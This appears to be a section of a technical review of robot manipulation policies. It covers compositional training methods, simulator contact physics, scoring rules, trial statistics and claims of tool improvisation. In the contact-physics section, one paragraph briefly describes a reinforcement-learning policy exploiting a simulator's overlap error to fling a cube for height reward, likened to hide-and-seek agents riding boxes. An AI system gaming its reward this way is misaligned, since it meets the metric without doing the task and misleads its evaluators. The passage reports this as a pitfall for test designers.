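*Action compositional training*, from July 2026, makes the missing demonstrations automatically. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, start from two tasks that the policy already knows, such as putting a mug on a round plate and a cube on a rectangular tray. To get the mug onto the tray, they steer the policy through its internal representation of the instruction. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the average representations for the two tasks. At each step the method changes the current representation $h$ to

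$$h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2),$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. (This is a simplified form of their equation.) At the start the method pushes the policy towards the first task, so it reaches for the mug. Halfway through it adds nothing, and by the end it pushes towards the second task, so the mug goes to the tray. A simulator discards the failures, and the successful runs, with a new instruction attached, become training data.

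After this training, π0.5's success rate rose from 35.5% to 88.2% on one set of originally new combinations and from 46.6% to 95.6% on another. But the added demonstrations showed the tested combinations, so these were no longer new, and the later scores are better used as $S_{\text{trained}}$ in the formula for $R$. They show that the tasks weren't too hard for π0.5, whose original scores were only about 40% and 49% of the later ones.

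Applying the steering to π0 during the test, without retraining, raised success on the two sets from 2% and 16% to 81% and 85%. π0 must already have learned most of what the new combinations required, in a form that could be recombined, but the instruction alone wasn't enough for it to do so. The steering also required a person to specify which two tasks to join.

In *ReGuide*, from September, Zhang and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and add a program that tracks which object the policy is moving the hand toward. If it is the wrong object, the program moves the hand near the right one, to a position based on the training demonstrations, and returns control to the policy. The program also limits some of the policy's later movements and can finish a stalled release.

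Each of the first three groups of tests changes one thing, either the destination, the object or the surrounding scene. A fourth group uses unfamiliar objects, which tests novelty more than recombination. Averaged over the first three groups, π0.5 rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. The simulator supplied the exact positions of the objects. When a vision system had to find them instead, the average over all four groups fell from 94.5% to 87.5%.

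On a real robot, successes on new pairings rose from 7 to 73 out of 80 attempts. In the 20 attempts that involved pushing an object instead of lifting it, successes rose from 0 to 20.

People designed the part of ReGuide that separates the object from the movement, so its scores show that the policy's skills can be reused but do not show that the policy recombines them on its own. Similarly, A²-VLA performed well with something new once people had supplied the functional region where it should act.

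*CRAFT*, from October, tries to change the policy itself. Yang and colleagues demonstrated picking up cubes of four colours and putting each one only on the plate of the same colour. As in the poor five-combination training set described earlier, the cube's colour always predicts the plate.

1. The policy forms two internal summaries. The *skill representation* uses the image and the instruction, and the *state representation* uses only the image.
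2. CRAFT takes an image from a demonstration, for example one in which the robot is about to pick up the blue cube for the blue plate, and changes the instruction to "pick the red cube and place it on the blue plate". No demonstration shows what to do next from this image.
3. Another demonstration does show the robot picking up the red cube. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the state representation from that demonstration, and trains the skill representation so that the policy predicts the demonstrated movement.
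4. If the altered instruction changes only a later step, such as the plate, the robot should still pick up the blue cube, so the original movement remains the right answer.

Both kinds of altered example are necessary. With π0.5, success on the 12 new combinations was 14.7% without the examples in step 4, 0.4% without those in step 3, and 84.2% with both. On a real robot, success on new combinations rose from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60, while success on familiar combinations stayed at 19 of 20.

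The table shows success on new combinations before and after each remedy. A dash means the researchers didn't test the remedy with that model. The ReGuide figures exclude the unfamiliar objects.

| Remedy and test | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action compositional training, new layouts | 35.5% → 88.2% | 2.0% → 85.9% | – |
| Action compositional training, new goals | 46.6% → 95.6% | 16.0% → 90.5% | – |
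| ReGuide, one element changed | 35.5% → 94.5% | – | 8.0% → 72.5% |
| CRAFT, cube and plate | 8.4% → 84.2% | 2.8% → 64.3% | 1.1% → 72.1% |
| CRAFT, cube, plate and button | 0.7% → 62.6% | 0.3% → 40.7% | 1.1% → 31.9% |

The starting scores for CRAFT come from retraining the whole model on the demonstrations. π0.5 scored 46.3% on cubes and plates after a lighter form of retraining that adjusts far fewer of the vision-language part's parameters, so part of the original problem was how the policy had been adapted. The final scores are also somewhat inflated because, for every method, Yang and colleagues chose the version of the policy that did best on the new combinations and reported its score from those same trials.

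CRAFT's new combinations are only partly new to the policy. Just 12 are missing from the demonstrations, so the altered instructions used in training are the same ones used in the test. No demonstration shows the red cube being put on the blue plate, for example, but the policy has been trained to respond to that instruction. The gain is still real, because the policy had no demonstration to copy. A stricter test would also leave some combinations out of the altered instructions.

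### What pick-and-place tests leave out

In nearly all of these tests, the robot picks something up and puts it somewhere. The gripper acts directly on the target, so there is no tool, and there are very few actions. A new combination mostly changes where the arm has to go, which is why ReGuide can do so much by moving the hand to the right place.

A tool makes the elements depend on each other much more. Swapping a spoon for a ruler changes the path the wrist must follow, and swapping dough for a sponge changes how hard the robot must press. Moving the hand beside the right tool would solve neither problem. Even a policy that followed every instruction perfectly could fail, because its demonstrations may not include the movement it needs.

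A more specific difficulty is that CRAFT relies on the assumption that changing a later step of a task doesn't affect what the robot should do now. This holds for the cubes, which the robot can pick up the same way whatever plate comes next, but often not for tools. A robot that is going to lift nuts needs to hold a spoon with the bowl facing up, while pressing dough with the back of the bowl may require a different grip. Toussaint and colleagues' planner worked out whole paths at once for this reason. Step 4 of CRAFT would sometimes train the robot to use the wrong grip if it were applied to such tasks unchanged.

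The failures probably carry over to tools better than the successes do. A policy that puts the bottle on the rack because bottles went there in training has trouble following instructions, and giving it a tool wouldn't fix that. But success with cubes and plates doesn't show whether a policy could adjust a movement to a new pairing of tool and target. *TOOLDEX*'s held-out combinations could test that, provided a single policy trains on many of the other combinations and the experimenters also measure how well it does when none are held out.

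## What a success shows: simulator, scoring rule and novelty

Suppose a simulated robot that has never lifted sand with a spoon does so nine times out of ten. The simulated sand may not behave like real sand. The scoring rule may count an episode as a success even if half the sand ended up on the table. And "never" may mean only that the task's demonstrations didn't include lifting sand with a spoon, while the pretraining data for the robot's policy did.

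### How a simulator computes contact

In the simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm that Hickok (2026) describes in *SO-101 Bench*, physics runs at 240 steps a second and the policy acts 30 times a second, so each action lasts eight physics steps. A typical physics engine does the following at each step:

1. It compares the objects' shapes and finds the points where they touch or overlap.
2. It looks for forces that keep the objects apart. If $g$ is the gap between two surfaces and $f_n$ the force pushing them apart, then $g \ge 0$, $f_n \ge 0$ and $g f_n = 0$, so the surfaces push on each other only when they touch.
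3. It limits friction to $|f_t| \le \mu f_n$, where $f_t$ is the sideways force and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. With $\mu = 0.4$, a spoon pressing down with 5 newtons can resist a sideways push of up to 2 newtons.
4. It uses the total force $f$ to update each object's velocity and then its position:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + \frac{h}{m} f, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_{t+h},$$

where $h$ is the length of the step and $m$ the object's mass.

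Solving these conditions exactly for many contacts at once is slow, so engines usually approximate the solution. Many let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart as if a spring were between them.

Tools cause several problems for this method. A thin spatula moving face down at one metre per second covers about 4 millimetres between steps, so it can pass through a 1-millimetre plate without the engine detecting an overlap. Some engines can check the space in between, with more computation. Engines also tend to replace complicated shapes with simpler ones that have no hollows. If a hook is simplified this way, the new shape fills the space where the cube should go.

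Impacts are too brief for the physics engine's time step. Suppose a half-kilogram hammer hits a nail at 3 metres per second and stops within half a millisecond. The average force is 3,000 newtons. If the engine spreads the same blow over one step of $1/240$ of a second, the force is only 360 newtons. A nail that needs 1,000 newtons to move would go into the wood in reality but would not move in the simulation.

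Sand and nuts are hard to simulate because they involve so many contacts. Ten thousand grains that each touch six others make 30,000 contacts to solve at every step, so developers often use fewer, larger grains, which flow differently. Simulating soft materials such as dough requires many moving points per object and measurements of the material's stiffness. All the simulated objects in *SO-101 Bench* are rigid.

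A policy can also profit from the errors. Suppose a hook moving at 1.2 metres per second ends a step 5 millimetres inside a 50-gram cube, and the engine treats the overlap as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. The spring then holds

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.005^2 = 0.125 \text{ joules},$$

enough to throw the cube about 25 centimetres into the air, although nothing did the work of compressing it. If the reward depends on the cube's height, reinforcement learning will favour this flick over a careful lift, much as the hide-and-seek agents learned to ride their boxes. A policy that imitates people is less likely to find such a trick, because nobody demonstrated it.

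### RoboDojo's tool tasks

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents 42 simulated and 18 real tasks for two-armed robots. A few involve tools. In one, the robot picks up a broom, passes it to its other hand and sweeps blocks into a dustpan. In another, it uses a set square to push three blocks into a straight row. The task closest to hammering is striking all the keys of a xylophone with a mallet.

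The simulated results in the table are from September and appear in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Scores run from 0 to 100 and on many tasks include credit for partial progress.

| Policy | All tasks: score | All tasks: success | Broom: score | Mallet: score | Set square: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.0 | 22.5% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 50.0 |
| DM0.5 | 24.9 | 19.3% | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
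| G0.5 | 20.2 | 14.9% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 20.1 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenWAM-α | 17.2 | 11.9% | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experienced people who controlled the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment averaged 80.4, with 76.0% success.

The overall scores are a poor measure of tool use. DM0.5 and G0.5 were among the best policies overall but almost never completed any of these three tasks. The broom task also tests more than sweeping, because half of its episodes change the background, lighting, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the leading policy in July, scored 22.0 in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the altered ones across the 12 tasks with such changes.

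GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 chose positions for the robot's grippers, and ordinary planning software moved the arms there. They also received a text describing each task and its scoring stages, which the other policies didn't get. Much of the model's apparent weakness was in the software around it. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-6 Astra but let it see every earlier image from the episode, stopped each motion after about 0.8 seconds so that it could look again, and added depth estimates and code for calculating positions. On a selection of 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks, the score rose from 29.7 to 50.3.

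### The same policy in simulation and on a real robot

RoboDojo's real tests also include the broom. Ten policies had ten trials each, and none completed the task. Only π0.5 earned partial credit, averaging 7.5 points. People controlling the same robot succeeded every time.

RoboDojo's simulated and real results can't show how accurate its simulator is. Chen and colleagues say that the simulated and real tasks are not matched pairs, and they trained the policies separately for each set. Of the ten policies tested both ways, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical orders.

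Hickok made a closer comparison by running five systems unchanged in the simulator and on the real arm, testing each on the same 45 arrangements of objects in both. Four were policies trained only on simulated demonstrations, and the fifth was a language-model agent that used one of those policies for grasping.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
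| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, but each did worse on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit, but that advice may hold only for policies trained in simulation, because policies seem to do best in the kind of environment they trained in. *GSWorld* (2025) tested two policies trained only on real data, which averaged 50% and 55% success in reality and 41% and 43.5% in simulation. In *X2Real* (2026), another policy trained without simulated data succeeded at putting glasses on a wooden shelf 70% of the time in reality but never in simulation.

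*X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general tasks, which fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. Many tool tasks resemble the precision tasks, so 0.74 is probably the better guide for them. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897, so simulation can be useful even with soft objects.

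Simulated and real success rates can differ even when they are highly correlated. If every policy succeeded exactly half as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation would be perfect. *MANIGUARD* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.91 for task success, concludes that simulation can predict which policy is safer but not how unsafe a policy is. Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing GPT-6 Astra on real robots because its movements damaged equipment, and a simulated score doesn't include such damage.

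Simulators can also hide how slow a policy is. Hickok's agent took a median of 197 seconds per real attempt, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, but the time limit didn't count the time the model spent computing. Such delays do no harm when the target is a block on a table, but they would matter if the robot had to stir a sauce before it burned.

None of Hickok's tasks involves a tool. The size of the gap for hooks, brooms or hammers could be quite different.

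### Five ways to score a hammer test

Suppose a robot has to drive in a nail. It picks up the hammer, raises it and swings. The hammer passes within 2 centimetres of every position on the demonstrated path, but its head lands beside the nail. The robot then makes seven more attempts, each with a new nail, and drives the nail in on one of them.

Suppose also that the scoring rule gives 20 points for picking up the hammer, 20 for raising it above the nail, 20 for touching the nail and 40 for driving it in.

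| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Final success, first attempt | 0% |
| Partial progress, first attempt | 40 out of 100 |
| Path-following, first attempt | 100% |
| Best of eight attempts | 100% |
| Average success over eight attempts | 12.5% |

A path-following score, like SimToolReal's progress score, doesn't measure whether the nail goes in. Awarding points for partial progress helps locate a failure, but the test's designer chooses how many points each stage is worth. A failed swing that earns 40 points under one scheme would earn at most 20 if driving in the nail were worth 80 and the earlier stages shared the rest. Counting the best of eight attempts, as RobotSmith does with its tool designs, shows only what the robot can sometimes do.

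These differences affect published results. On a real robot, π0.5 averaged 28 points over ten attempts to fill a pen holder, though it never completed the task. In RoboDojo's September ranking by score, π0.5 was ninth, but the three policies just below it all had higher success rates.

Large differences in performance usually remain when the scoring rule changes. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot directly with a version that left most of the movement to π0.5. Over 50 matched attempts each, the combined version succeeded 48% of the time with an average score of 62.6, while direct control succeeded 26% of the time with an average score of 37.8.

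### What ten trials can show

A robot that succeeds 7 times in 10 has an observed success rate $\hat p$ of 0.7, but its long-run rate could be quite different. Hickok uses the *Wilson interval*, which for $n$ trials runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 7 successes in 10, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. For 70 in 100, it runs from 60% to 78%.

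With no successes in 10 trials, the interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 28%. The real broom results therefore rule out a policy that sweeps well, but not one that succeeds one time in ten.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of variation when they repeated their real tests. When π0.5 had to put objects in a safe and close it, the standard deviation of its success rate over three rounds of ten trials was 23.1 percentage points. Each round's success rate is a multiple of 10%, so two rounds must have had the same rate and the third differed by 40 points. The average over all 18 tasks varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

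Testing two policies on the same arrangements removes some of the noise from the comparison. On Hickok's real robot, the agent succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and Galaxea 0.5 in 24. The agent solved 10 arrangements that Galaxea 0.5 failed, and Galaxea 0.5 solved 5 that the agent failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the agent's lead could easily be luck.

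Scoring rules with large jumps make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that RoboDojo scores varied most on tasks where full success earns 100 points and anything less earns at most 50. They ran 23 such tasks on four arrangements each and the other 19 on one arrangement each.

### A banana and a dustpan

The best-known recent case of a robot improvising with a tool comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026). The company gave its general robot policy, GEN-1.5, five minutes of recorded human demonstrations, roughly 50 examples, of brushing a block into a bowl. The policy had already been pretrained for more than eight months, and training on the recordings took at most about ten adjustments of its weights.

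Given a banana instead of the brush, the robot used it to sweep the block into the bowl. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, a movement that was not in the demonstrations.

The company gives no success rate for either demonstration, so the videos show that the robot can do these things at least once, but not how often it tried and failed. The company's published success rates cover ten practised tasks and average 59% after the policy had seen a single example and 83% after training on five minutes of data per task. According to IoT Tech News (2026), brushing a cube into a bowl was one of the ten.

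The banana is weaker evidence than the dustpan. A policy that repeated its brushing movement with whatever it was holding would also push the block into the bowl, if the object was about the right length. The dustpan required a different movement, so copying the demonstrations can't explain it. The movement must have come from pretraining, or from combining things learned there. The company also reports that improvisation became stronger with fewer adjustments to the weights, which suggests that pretraining was the source.

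To check whether the dustpan trick was in the policy's pretraining data, the developers searched the descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes for those closest in meaning to their query. The closest matches bore little resemblance to the task, and the company says that, to its knowledge, the pretraining data contains no dustpan used this way.

How much this rules out depends on what the descriptions mention. Suppose the trick appeared in one scene in 100,000, or about 19 scenes, and each description had a 20% chance of mentioning it. The chance that all 19 descriptions left it out would be $0.8^{19}$, or about 1.4%, so a search would probably find a trick this common. But it would miss a trick that appeared in only one scene 80% of the time, and if the descriptions recorded only the overall job, such as "cleaning the kitchen", they could omit the trick every time.

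The search also gives little evidence about related movements. Someone who slides a spatula under an egg and tips it onto a plate makes much the same movement as the robot with the dustpan, but a description of that scene might not resemble the query. If GEN-1.5 learned the movement from spatulas and applied it to a dustpan, that would still be impressive recombination, but it would be different from inventing the movement.

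Searching the pretraining data by movement instead of by words would help. The strongest evidence would come from pretraining a second policy on data with no scooping and lifting, but that could take another eight months. Making a tool in a shape that has never existed is much quicker and guarantees that the tool is new, though not the movement.

RoboDojo's set-square task is similarly ambiguous. It has no training demonstrations, so the set square is an unseen tool for the policies trained on RoboDojo's data. But GPT-6 Astra's 50 points may partly reflect what it had already learned about set squares and straight lines.

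### Controls for a convincing test

For the hammer, a convincing test would compare several conditions:

- The robot uses the hammer it practised with, which shows how well it can carry out the task when nothing is new.
- It uses a newly made tool with an unfamiliar shape but a hard, flat face.
- It chooses between a working hammer and one that looks the same but has a foam head, after a chance to handle both. Their positions change from trial to trial.
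- It has only its gripper. If it still drives in the nail, the task doesn't need a tool.
- It faces a loose peg that it can push in with its fingers, and the hammer is so far away that fetching it uses up the time. Unlike the inverted trap tube, this makes an unnecessary habit costly.

The main score should be whether the nail is in the wood, with a record of contacts to confirm that the hammer drove it in. The experimenters should fix this rule and the number of attempts in advance, and report path-following and partial progress separately. They should also test the policies in random order and not tell the scorers which policy they are scoring. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* used blind, randomised comparisons in 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

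If the test begins in simulation, the experimenters can halve the physics time step and vary the friction without retraining the policy. A large drop in success would suggest that the policy relied on the simulator's particular settings. The experimenters should then test the same policy on a real robot in matched arrangements.

About 42 trials per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 40%, so the five conditions would need 210 real trials. Chen and colleagues completed 180 in about 3.4 hours, including scene resets. At that pace, testing one policy would take about four hours.
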